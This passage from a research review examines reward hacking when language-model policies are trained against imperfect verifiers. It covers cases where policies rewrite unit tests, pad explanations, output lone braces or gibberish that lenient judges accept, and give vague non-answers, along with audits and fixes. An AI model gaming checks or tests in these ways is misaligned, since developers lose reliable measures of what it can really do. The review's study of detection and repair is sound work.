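| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
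| Recall-only | Rewards relevant features but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Looks only at the word that states the decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
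| Outdated | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier led the policy to pad its explanations, because citing an extra feature never lowers the reward. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 and the training reward reached 0.988, while the exact score fell to 0.639. The recall-only verifier had a similar effect.

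The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every explanation full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps the policy had no differences in reward to learn from. The near-miss rules for decimal sums had stalled training in the same way.

The coarse, outdated and language-model verifiers did little harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and advantages depend mainly on this ranking.

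Arunkumar and colleagues could predict most of this with an audit before training. They wrote sets of explanations with known exact scores and measured each verifier's selection error s, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They then fitted

damage ≈ β × s × u

where the damage is the loss in exact score compared with exact-reward training, and u is the share of steps in which rewards differed within the group. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too highly on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For one sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207. The actual damage was 0.204.

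A second implementation of the experiment found an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. The sufficiency verifier lowered the exact score in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven, with losses between 0.017 and 0.096. The average loss in the original runs was 0.218. In one case the fitted formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the measured loss was 0.084. The team ruled out several explanations for the difference but couldn't find the cause.

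They present the audit as an answer to the finding that error rates don't predict damage. For a checker that only passes or fails an answer, however, selection error adds nothing to the average error rates. Let p be the false positive rate and n the false negative rate, and compare a correct answer with a wrong one. If the two verdicts are independent, the checker prefers the wrong answer with probability pn, and it ties with probability p(1 − n) + n(1 − p). Counting ties as half gives

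s = (p + n)/2

which is (1 − J)/2. A rare trigger barely changes this number, just as it barely changes J. The audit could expose padding because the team had included explanations that cited every feature. An auditor of a hardened answer checker would similarly have to include the trigger in the test answers, and so would have to find it first.

When the policy was Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, the sufficiency verifier did no clear damage (0.017 ± 0.039). After longer fine-tuning made the policy more competent, the damage rose to 0.087 ± 0.031. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a certain competence before the hack takes hold. However, the difference between the two results is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it only hints at a threshold.

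### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

A policy may have seen an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes. A separate program checks whether the model solved the original problem.

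Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The team then collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. The team kept every example that passed, as developers often do. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples (about 1.2%) were cheats.

They then used these examples to fine-tune the six models that hadn't cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models almost never cheated at first, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B later cheated in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peaks, and their real accuracy fell. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, so exposure to the exploit wasn't enough by itself. When they removed the cheats from the examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

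The examples also affected how models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without the examples, changed the target instead.

A model that only boxes an answer cannot edit the checker, so this exploit doesn't carry over to ordinary mathematics training. But audits have found wrong answers that rule-based checkers accept, so Khalifa and colleagues' claim that answer matching leaves "no loophole to exploit" is too strong.

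Their fine-tuning result could still matter for mathematics, because developers often use the same checker to select example solutions. If the checker accepts a wrong answer that contains a trigger, that answer can enter the fine-tuning data and make the trigger more common before reinforcement learning begins. Hardening helps only with the errors it has removed. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by having a more reliable judge inspect the examples once, which takes much less computation than judging every rollout.

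### How planted errors differ from leftover ones

Planting errors gives strong evidence about cause and effect, because the researcher changes only the checker. These experiments show that a flaw can ruin a run even if it rarely affects rewards at the start. But most of the planted flaws were easy to trigger. "Certainly" is an ordinary way to begin a response, a model can easily get a sum nearly right, and the fine-tuned Qwen model already cited more features than it needed. A developer who saw the resulting rewards in a sample of rollouts could quickly fix the flaw.

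A hardened checker should have fewer common triggers left, and these experiments were too short to test very rare ones. In 500 steps of 256 rollouts, a trigger that occurs once per million rollouts would have about a 12% chance of appearing at all.

Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges that grade responses against a rubric. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias had less to do with the task. This supports the idea that harder triggers take longer to find, but it is unclear whether policies would have exploited the other two biases given more steps.

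None of these studies ran a more direct test of whether hardening only postpones exploitation. A researcher could plant several triggers with different initial frequencies, from one in a hundred to one in a million, then remove each one when the policy began to exploit it and continue training. If the policy found the others in turn, the waiting times would show how long each repair had delayed exploitation. Repeating the test with a more capable policy would show whether those delays shrink.

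In the decimal-sum experiments, Egashira and colleagues wanted to reject English answers, but OLMo exploited a weakness in the language-detection software they used. So policies can find flaws that researchers didn't plant. This flaw was easy to find and let the policy receive rewards for correct answers, so it did little harm.

Leftover errors in real tests can also be much less damaging than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares policies trained on the same programming tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests gave 8.37 points of extra reward during training, but after 400 steps, the policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than those trained with the larger set.

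The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs that the original tests accepted. In the largest group of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the policy had no single trick to learn. Doubling the length of training didn't make accepted errors more common. The experiments used programming tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't establish what a larger policy would do with a mathematics checker.

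## Math training runs scored by a second judge

Experiments with planted errors show how much harm a flaw can do, but not whether the flaws left in a real checker cause harm. Huang and colleagues tested real checkers by comparing the training reward at each checkpoint with an oracle reward from GPT-4o. With a rule-based checker, the two rewards stayed close. The clear failure came after they added a fine-tuned language model to make the checker more lenient.

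### One policy, several rewards

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, and the training problems came from DeepScaleR, one of the datasets in the same team's audit. Each GRPO iteration used eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, or 8,192 responses in total. The team applied no penalty for drifting from the initial policy. Each run took about three days on 32 GPUs.

One run used Math-Verify alone. The others used a hybrid verifier, in which Math-Verify checks every response and a language model rechecks any that Math-Verify rejects. A response earns the reward if either accepts it. One hybrid used an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Another used the same model after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's.

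| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 41.0% | |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | Close throughout |
| Hybrid, unmodified model | 57.3% | Close throughout |
| Hybrid, fine-tuned model | 55.6% | Far apart after about 450 iterations |

At around iteration 450, the training reward from the fine-tuned hybrid jumped. GPT-4o's score did not rise with it, and fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had stopped solving problems and was giving a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish instead of an answer. Its benchmark accuracy also collapsed, but the table doesn't show this because it gives each run's best checkpoint, which can come from before the collapse.

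The failure recurred on other data. On Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics dataset, the reward from the fine-tuned hybrid diverged at about step 400 of 700. The best accuracy in that run was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, the divergence began after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2. The policy then scored 35.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the score to 41.4%.

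A hybrid of Math-Verify and general-verifier, a language model that other researchers had trained to check answers, did better than Math-Verify alone on all three datasets, with 57.0%, 60.6% and 45.0%. This is surprising because general-verifier had accepted up to 28.5% of the strings that Huang and colleagues designed to fool it.

### Why the lenient part failed

As with the pair of programs in *CWM*, neither part of a hybrid can correct the other's false positives. Math-Verify can grant a reward but cannot block one, because every response it rejects goes to the second judge, including responses that contain no mathematics.

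Most of the answers that reach the language model are wrong, because Math-Verify has already accepted most of the correct ones. Suppose a policy solves 600 of 1,000 problems and Math-Verify accepts 564 of those solutions. The model then judges the remaining 36 correct answers and about 400 wrong ones. If it accepts half of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it adds rewards for 18 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

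The static tests gave no sign that the fine-tuned model was dangerous. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised average precision across four datasets from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. On DeepScaleR alone, precision barely changed (70% to 69%), while recall rose from 50% to 58%. The DeepScaleR figures imply that the fine-tuned model accepted about a fifth more wrong answers than the original, an increase that seems too small to explain why one training run would stay healthy and another collapse.

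The attack tests also don't explain much. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to accept empty symbols (29.5%, up from 23.6%) and prefixes that assert the answer is correct (35.0%, up from 21.7%). But it halved the model's acceptance of gibberish, from 20.8% to 10.6%, and gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy later used against it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the unmodified model, but this is hard to reconcile with their own results. The same base policy learned to write a lone brace when it trained against the fine-tuned model, and writing a brace takes the same skill whichever verifier scores it.

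One possible explanation is that average attack rates may hide a few strings that nearly always work. The team drew one string at random from each type for each problem, so an acceptance rate of 29.5% could mean that every symbol works about 30% of the time, or that a few symbols nearly always work and the rest never do. A policy that solves more than half of its problems gains little from a trick that works 30% of the time, but would gain a lot from one that nearly always works.

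Luck may also have contributed to the unmodified verifier's one clean run. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that used the same language-model judge but different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that took over within about 170 steps. If the unmodified verifier had a similar chance of failing, a single run would stay clean about half the time.

That caution also applies to the run with the best agreement. Huang and colleagues trained against a hybrid with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, which returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. The training reward never differed from the oracle reward by more than 0.004, and the difference did not grow. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 21.7% at step 550, near the end of training. The best checkpoints with the other DeepScaleR rewards scored between 15.3% and 20.4%.

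Huang and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. Training on a plain choice between right and wrong may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant wording. An xVerify model with 0.5 billion parameters resisted the designed strings as well as the larger one did, so size probably isn't the explanation. However, the xVerify models and the hacked verifier also had different training data, and only one discriminative verifier has been used in a training run here, so it is too early to credit the verdict-only format with the result.

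### What leniency gains

Developers add these models because rejecting correct answers harms training. To measure the harm, Xu and colleagues had two large language models reassess rollouts from policies trained against Prime Verifier. On average, about 20% of rollouts were correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for about half of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from roughly 15% of problems because every rollout received the same reward of zero, even though at least one was correct.

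TinyV, their remedy, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that answers only "True" or "False". It works like the second stage of the hybrids above and adds about 6% to training time. (Huang and colleagues' hybrid with the unmodified model added 25.7%.) The team trained two policies on 5,000 problems whose correct answers Prime Verifier had sometimes refused:

| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
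|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% | 54.46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% | 57.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% | 59.97% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The gain is still real, since policies should be able to answer such problems. But a developer whose dataset has mostly numerical answers should expect a smaller one.

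The larger concern is that these results don't measure TinyV's own errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false positive rate is unreported. When the team reassessed rollouts, they looked for correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, not for wrong answers that had been rewarded. The benchmark scores make a collapse like the one at iteration 450 very unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest amount of reward for wrong answers.

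A more accurate verifier does not always improve training by a comparable amount. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at judging answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. This is probably because policies adapt to a strict checker. In the same study, policies learned to add an answer box, which let Math-Verify read their answers. Once a policy writes in notation the strict checker can read, that checker makes fewer mistakes for a more tolerant verifier to correct.

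Adding a second judge therefore offers gains of roughly one to three points but risks ruining the training run. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone when they have both high precision and high recall, and combining rules with a discriminative model otherwise.

### What the second judge could miss

The close agreement between Math-Verify and GPT-4o is good evidence that the policy did not earn most of its reward from exploits. A policy that relied mainly on braces or gibberish would have produced an obvious gap between the two scores, as happened with the fine-tuned verifier. The agreement is much weaker evidence against exploits that earned only a small share of the reward.

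GPT-4o scored responses to 1,000 problems per checkpoint. A trick that appeared in one response per 1,000 would have changed the comparison by 0.001, too little to notice on a plotted curve. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In the static audit, Math-Verify missed 6.5% of correct answers on DeepScaleR. If it missed the same share of the policy's correct answers and the policy solved 60% of the problems, it would reject 39 correct responses per 1,000, and the training reward should be about four points below the oracle reward. A gap of exactly zero would mean either that the policy had learned to write answers Math-Verify could parse, or that Math-Verify was accepting about 39 wrong responses per 1,000.

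It is also unclear what the oracle reward measured. The main text of the paper describes GPT-4o as the oracle, but an appendix caption defines oracle rewards as those a model receives "when judged by combining with GPT-4o". If the team combined GPT-4o with Math-Verify as they did in their hybrids, GPT-4o would have seen only the answers that Math-Verify rejected. Any wrong answer that Math-Verify accepted would then have counted as correct in both scores, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The comparison would still have exposed the fine-tuned verifier, since Math-Verify rejects a lone brace. The paper doesn't make clear which method the team used, and the strength of the evidence for rule-based checkers depends on it.

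GPT-4o can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which it approved single symbols and stock opening phrases 14.6% of the time on average. This error rate would have made the gap between the two judges' scores look smaller than it was, but it would not have hidden the collapse, because a verifier that accepts a string nearly every time still gives much higher scores than a judge that accepts it 15% of the time. A policy that wrote plausible but wrong mathematics would be harder to detect, especially if the wrong answer in the dataset misled both judges.

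Training reward can diverge from true reward even when the checker uses deterministic rules. In one logic task that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model was supposed to find the rule behind the examples' labels, but a rule-based checker tested only whether it had labelled them correctly. The two rewards diverged from about step 250. An answer checker is less exposed to this problem when the developer wants only the final answer, but it also doesn't check how the policy reached that answer.

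### Leaky tests against repaired tests

Switching from Math-Verify to a hybrid changes how many correct answers earn a reward as well as how many wrong ones do. A better way to measure the effect of repairing false positives is to change only the flawed check and keep the policy, problems and amount of training fixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* does this with 250 short Python tasks, replacing each task's original set of about three leaky tests with about a hundred automatically generated ones.

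The study's main criterion, set before the experiment, was that the leaky tests would count as harmless on average if policies trained with them ended less than 1.5 points behind on new tasks. The difference after 400 steps was 0.20 points, well inside that margin, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

Those numbers are small partly because the policies learned little. Training improved them by about two points on average across all the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the benefit, and a margin of 1.5 points would have allowed most of it to be lost. Policies that changed so little also had little opportunity to amplify an error.

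Depending on the model, every rewarded program was wrong in 12% to 14% of the rollout groups that had at least one rewarded program. In such a group, all the positive advantage goes to wrong programs, so the update can only push the policy in a bad direction. If ordinary false positives were enough to start a spiral, these groups should have become more common.

The study tested for this growth in 12 new runs of 800 steps, using DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. It again fixed the criterion in advance, and no run showed a clear rise. For the DeepSeek model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the run. The test was much less sensitive for the Llama model and would have missed a rise of about four points nearly two times in three. All the runs reused the same 250 tasks, so they show persistence on those tasks but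 provide little evidence about a larger collection.

This is evidence that not every accepted error will grow with enough training. The wrong programs shared no trigger that the policy could reuse across tasks. Many of the remaining errors in a mathematics checker may be similar, such as a rounding coincidence that helps with only one problem. The result doesn't apply to an error with a reusable trigger, such as a string that passes on every problem.

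It also complicates the case for hardening, because the repaired tests removed the inflated reward but made almost no measurable difference to what the policies could do. Their clearest benefit was a more accurate reward curve. A developer could get much of that benefit with little effort, because 16 sample programs per task from the untrained model were enough to predict where most of the unearned reward would occur (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives.

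### A verifier for counterexamples

A mathematical reward can test an answer's properties instead of comparing it with a stored answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to disprove false statements. They created these statements by removing one condition from each of a set of undergraduate theorems and keeping the results that were false. For example, a theorem about commutative groups may fail for groups in general. The policy must write one line of Python giving an object that meets the remaining conditions but violates the conclusion. A short program specific to that statement tests each condition.

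These programs must recognise many correct answers, so they have more room for error than a comparison with a reference answer. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all of them, and the team acknowledge that the programs rely on shortcuts that are incomplete in theory. Training still raised the share of new statements that Qwen3-4B could disprove at the first attempt from 30% to 50%.

To check whether this improvement was real, one author judged by hand whether 177 of the models' proposed counterexamples were valid. The author agreed with the programs on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. Zouak and colleagues traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty program and found no sign of reward hacking.

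The audit shows that most of the gain was genuine, but with two errors among 101 accepted answers, the true error rate among accepted answers could be as high as about 7%. The audited answers also came from test statements, each of which has its own checking program. If the policy had learned to exploit a mistake in the checking program for one training statement, it would have earned reward on that statement during training, but the mistake would not have appeared in the test. The audit could therefore catch only tricks that work across many programs. To look for exploits specific to training statements, the author would have had to judge rollouts from training.

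A separate check, on true theorems, did find a problem. Every training statement was false, so a policy never had to recognise a true one to earn reward. The team asked the trained policies about 347 true theorems. One policy, trained with a reward of 1 for any object that violated the conclusion, whether or not it met the remaining conditions, recognised 65% of the theorems as true. Another, which had also received partial credit for each condition the object met and a penalty for giving up, recognised only 34%. Both disproved about half of the false statements, so their scores on the training task did not reveal the difference.

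### How long these runs really are

Papers usually give run length in steps, which can mislead because a step may contain 32 responses or 8,192. The total number of responses is a better guide to whether a rare trigger had a chance to appear. The last column assumes a trigger that occurs in one response per million throughout the run.

| Run | Steps | Responses per step | Total responses | Chance that the trigger appears |
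|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | over 99% |
| Huang and colleagues, Skywork-OR1 | 700 | 8,192 | 5.7 million | over 99% |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR, up to the divergence | 450 | 8,192 | 3.7 million | 97% |
| Xu and colleagues | about 470 | 1,024 | 480,000 | 38% |
| Zouak and colleagues | about 1,750 | about 32 | 56,000 | 5% |

By this measure, Huang and colleagues' runs are not short. On Skywork-OR1, their policy produced slightly more responses than R1-Zero did, although R1-Zero trained for nearly fifteen times as many steps. The counterexample run had more than twice as many steps as theirs but about one hundredth as many responses, so its lack of exploits provides almost no evidence about rare triggers.

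But after an exploit first appears, it also needs further updates to become common. A trigger that the policy first produces at step 650 of 700 has only 50 steps left to spread, while one that appears at the same fraction of a 10,400-step run has more than 700. A clean result after 700 very large steps is therefore weaker evidence about a run of 10,000 steps than it would seem from the total number of responses. The runs with a second score also used policies with no more than 7 billion parameters, and a trigger that such a policy produces once in a million responses might be much more common or much rarer in a larger one.

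Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing an oracle reward alongside the training reward, and both the final and the best checkpoint. The training reward and the best checkpoint alone can hide reward hacking, as Huang and colleagues' experiment shows. On DeepScaleR, the best checkpoint from their hacked run scored 55.6%, and the best from the healthy run with Math-Verify alone scored 55.0%. Someone who saw only those two scores and a rising reward curve would have chosen the hacked run's verifier, even though it rewarded a single brace.

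## Exploits reported in practice, and what followed the fix

Detailed case reports of policies exploiting rule-based mathematics checkers are very scarce. A good one would describe the flaw, the training step at which the policy began to use it, how the developers noticed, what they changed, and whether the policy then found another exploit. Gupta and Joshi tabulate 16 studies of training with an imperfect verifier. No policy in these studies learned to earn rewards for wrong answers through an accidental flaw in a rule-based mathematics checker. The exploits in the table involve planted errors, learned rewards, files that the policy could overwrite, or a checker for logic puzzles.

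Such an exploit may still have happened. Gupta and Joshi searched databases of research papers for work on verifier errors, so they would probably have missed a bug that a developer mentioned only in an issue tracker, or fixed between two runs without mentioning it.

### Flaws found without a training run

People have found false positives in mathematics checkers by testing the programs or reading their code. Xin, for example, found the off-by-one error by auditing the checker, not by watching a policy exploit it.

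Hugging Face closed one loophole in *Math-Verify* before anyone reported a policy using it. Suppose a problem asks for the solutions of x² < 4, and the reference answer is the interval (−2, 2). A checker that treats an inequality as equivalent to its solution set would accept "x² < 4", copied from the question. According to its documentation, *Math-Verify* rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval because a model could otherwise learn to return the inequality unsolved. The documentation doesn't report any model doing this.

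The rule also rejects −2 < x < 2, a correct and finished answer. A developer who notices these rejections can allow inequalities again with a single setting, which would reopen the loophole.

Hugging Face also recommends stricter settings for rewards than for ordinary evaluation. Math-Verify can repair malformed LaTeX, such as a fraction without its braces, before comparing answers. For training, the developers advise turning this repair off so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. Some correct answers lose their reward at first, but a policy can learn to format them properly. Turning the repair off also removes steps that might accidentally turn a wrong answer into the right one. The developers also warn that in multiple-choice questions, combining the search for answer letters with other kinds of extraction may pick up a stray A, B, C or D from the surrounding text.

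GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the Verl training library. A function that compares mathematical answers used Python's "eval", which runs text as code, so an answer could contain instructions for the computer checking it. Better equivalence rules would not help if an answer could take control of the program that applies them.

The advisory is about human attackers and mentions no policy that exploited the flaw. It rates an attack as complex and difficult. A policy would have to write working code aimed at this particular function, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a stray brace.

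### Exploits seen during training

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) comes closer to a full case report, but its checker was a language model. The paper covers the training of two models on images and text, using many kinds of tasks, including mathematics and science problems. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 iterations, the policy learned to avoid committing to an answer. It answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and gave the speed in a relativity problem as "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language-model judges accepted these replies as correct.

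Both replies may well be true, which could be why the judges accepted them. A program that compares numbers would have rejected them, because neither is a number.

The team's final reward system requires the policy to put its answer between two special tokens and scores only the text between them. For mathematics, it compares numerical answers using SymPy and a tolerance, and checks other answers by exact matching or with a language model. The team also recommends writing unit tests for each domain's reward, based on the kinds of answers its tasks produce. They don't explain how they noticed the vague replies. They also don't describe a search for new exploits after the redesign, so their account doesn't show how well the new system would withstand a longer run.

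Gupta and Joshi report that a policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% during mathematics training when the reward came from a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. They avoided the problem by using the process reward model only when every rollout in a group had failed, so that most of the reward came from the final-answer check.

The deterministic checker in the logic task failed because it tested only the policy's labels, not whether the policy had found a rule. By step 500, the training reward exceeded the true reward by 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. One trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker had no parsing bug, so a developer looking only for coding mistakes would have missed the problem.

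### What followed a repair in other kinds of verifiers

The evidence from before and after a fix comes from verifiers that rely on language models, or from tasks outside mathematics. It can show how a fix might hold up, but rule-based answer checkers could behave differently.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) created tasks in which an AI agent uses simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Their verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list of actions. Some details, such as which email the agent replied to, must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the content of a message. The team also used this verifier as a reward for training.

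The agent found a weakness in tasks that only required it to look something up and tell the user the answer. The verdict on these tasks depends almost entirely on how a language model judges the final message, and the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code. In one task, it was supposed to name the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It sent a long series of nested conditional statements that named no one, and the judge accepted it.

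The gradual increase in complexity may help explain how the agent learned the exploit. A language model might accept a slightly confusing message occasionally and a very confusing one more often, so training could build up the exploit in stages. There are fewer such stages with a rule-based checker.

Froger and colleagues then added a second language-model check, which judged the message's style the same way for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. This is the clearest example of a single repair that held, but they don't say how many follow-up experiments they ran or how long these lasted. A few short runs would be much weaker evidence than one that continued for thousands of steps after the repair.

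Froger and colleagues' other tests might not have revealed the exploit. The verifier had a precision of 99% on 450 hand-labelled attempts, but those attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so they may not have included anything like the code-filled messages. The researchers also altered reference actions to see whether the verdict changed when it should. They acknowledge that these tests catch only the kinds of behaviour the testers anticipated.

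Gupta and Joshi describe a more thorough test of a repair. It comes from the study in which five of ten runs against a language-model judge had collapsed. The researchers collected examples of the judge's mistakes and trained it to reject them. False positives during policy training fell by more than 90%, and the collapses they caused stopped. But the researchers still found new weaknesses when they searched the hardened judge for them.

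These results are compatible because the search looked specifically for inputs that would fool the judge, while the policy could learn only from responses it happened to produce. Exploiting the new weaknesses also worked in only a minority of cases, so a policy might gain little from them except on problems it rarely solves, as the decimal-sum experiments suggest. The study shows that a repair can protect a particular training run without making the judge robust, but it doesn't show whether a longer run would have found the remaining weaknesses.

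Replacing the judge with a better one gave similarly mixed results in rubric-based training, where a judge marks each response against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges on medical and science questions. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

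According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the policy had not met rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge. The share showed no such trend under the stronger judge, which still credited some criteria that the panel rejected. A flat exploit rate is less alarming than a rising one because it suggests that training isn't amplifying the errors, but a developer would have to measure the rate more than once to tell which is happening.

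Repairing the graders of tool-using AI agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering success on the real tasks. But this was an evaluation, and the agents did not then train against the repaired graders. The remaining exploits might have been harmless, or they might have included exactly the behaviour that training would reinforce.

A repair can also introduce new errors. In an audit of programming tasks that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model wrote extra tests to catch wrong programs. These tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the known correct solution. If the same happened with a mathematics checker, developers would have a reason to loosen it again.

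### Rare, or unrecorded?

The lack of reported exploits in rule-based mathematics checkers may mean that such exploits are rare, or that they happen without anyone measuring or publishing them.

One reason to think exploits of rule-based checkers are rare is that these checkers normally reject the lone braces and empty outputs that fool language-model verifiers and ruin training runs. *Cooper*, which describes a method for training a policy and its reward model together, also starts from the observation that answers accepted by rule-based rewards are usually correct.

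Researchers have been quick to publish failures with other rewards, including exploits that appeared at around steps 170, 250 and 500. Huang and colleagues saw their fine-tuned verifier's score diverge from the second judge's near iteration 450, while Math-Verify's stayed close to it. Rule-based mathematics checkers are widely used, and a policy that stops solving problems is hard to overlook because its scores on other tests collapse. If these checkers often failed this badly, somebody would probably have reported it.

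Smaller exploits are much easier to miss. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that researchers usually have to infer reward hacking indirectly because they don't have the true reward for each rollout. Gupta and Joshi write that static audits may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

Exploits can also go unnoticed in evaluation. If a developer uses the same checker for the training reward and a benchmark, an exploit can raise both scores. Suppose the policy solves 70% of a 500-problem benchmark and the exploit adds half a percentage point. The standard error of that score is about two points, so the gain would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. Even with a different checker, the developer would struggle to detect such a small difference.

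Publication habits further limit the public record. A developer who finds a parser bug during a pilot run can fix it and start again, and has little reason to write a paper about it. Companies also run much of the longest training and don't have to disclose failed runs. Developers who fix a bug in a public library may describe the wrong verdict without mentioning whether a policy had learned to trigger it.

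The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that exploits of these checkers that ruin a run are uncommon. It is very weak evidence about exploits that earn a small share of the reward, and weak evidence about failures that would appear only in runs longer than the published ones.

Developers who kept the rollouts from finished runs could take a random sample of 3,000 rewarded responses from late in a run and have a more reliable judge check them. If all 3,000 were correct, the share of wrong answers among the rewarded responses would probably be below 0.1%. They could also check a separate sample from problems the policy seldom solved, because a successful exploit gets a larger advantage there. Repeating these checks at several checkpoints would show whether the share of wrong answers was growing.

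### Repairing one flaw or removing a whole class

A local patch blocks a known trigger, while other changes remove a whole class of errors, including triggers that nobody has found. For example, a developer could reject exact copies of the inequality in the question, but the policy could then write x² − 4 < 0. Requiring an interval rejects both versions and every other unsolved inequality. The program must also reject unsolved conditions written in set notation, or the policy could use them for the same trick.

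The fix to the logic checker removed a class of exploits in a similar way. It used an *isomorphic* verifier, which tests whether a proposed rule still works when the names in the task are changed, as a real rule would. A list of the original labels fails this test, so developers don't have to anticipate how a policy will write one. Gupta and Joshi report that the isomorphic verifier kept the gap between training reward and true reward near zero.

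For mathematics, the simplest change of this kind is to require answers in one canonical form. In the documentation for its NeMo Gym training environments, NVIDIA recommends exact matching once extraction has reduced a response to a canonical value, such as one allowed multiple-choice letter. Exact matching also works for integers if the checker accepts only digits, with an optional minus sign and no leading zeros, and the checker then needs no tolerance or symbolic simplification.

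Exact comparison prevents a particularly dangerous exploit, in which a policy finds a single string that earns the reward on every problem. A fixed string can earn the reward only on problems where it is the stored answer. If the stored answers are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 999, for instance, any fixed answer in that range works on one problem in 1,000. Longer training doesn't change this, although a policy can still earn rewards by giving answers that are easy to guess.

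The same approach is possible for several of the known or suspected flaws:

| Flaw | Local patch | Change that removes the class | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large answers pass when they are off by one | Tighten the tolerance | Compare whole numbers exactly | Rejects unrounded answers if the reference is rounded |
| An unsolved inequality passes | Reject exact copies of the question | Accept only solved intervals | Rejects solutions written as inequalities |
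| An unevaluated product passes | Reject the expression in the question | Accept only digits | Rejects other finished forms, such as binomial coefficients |
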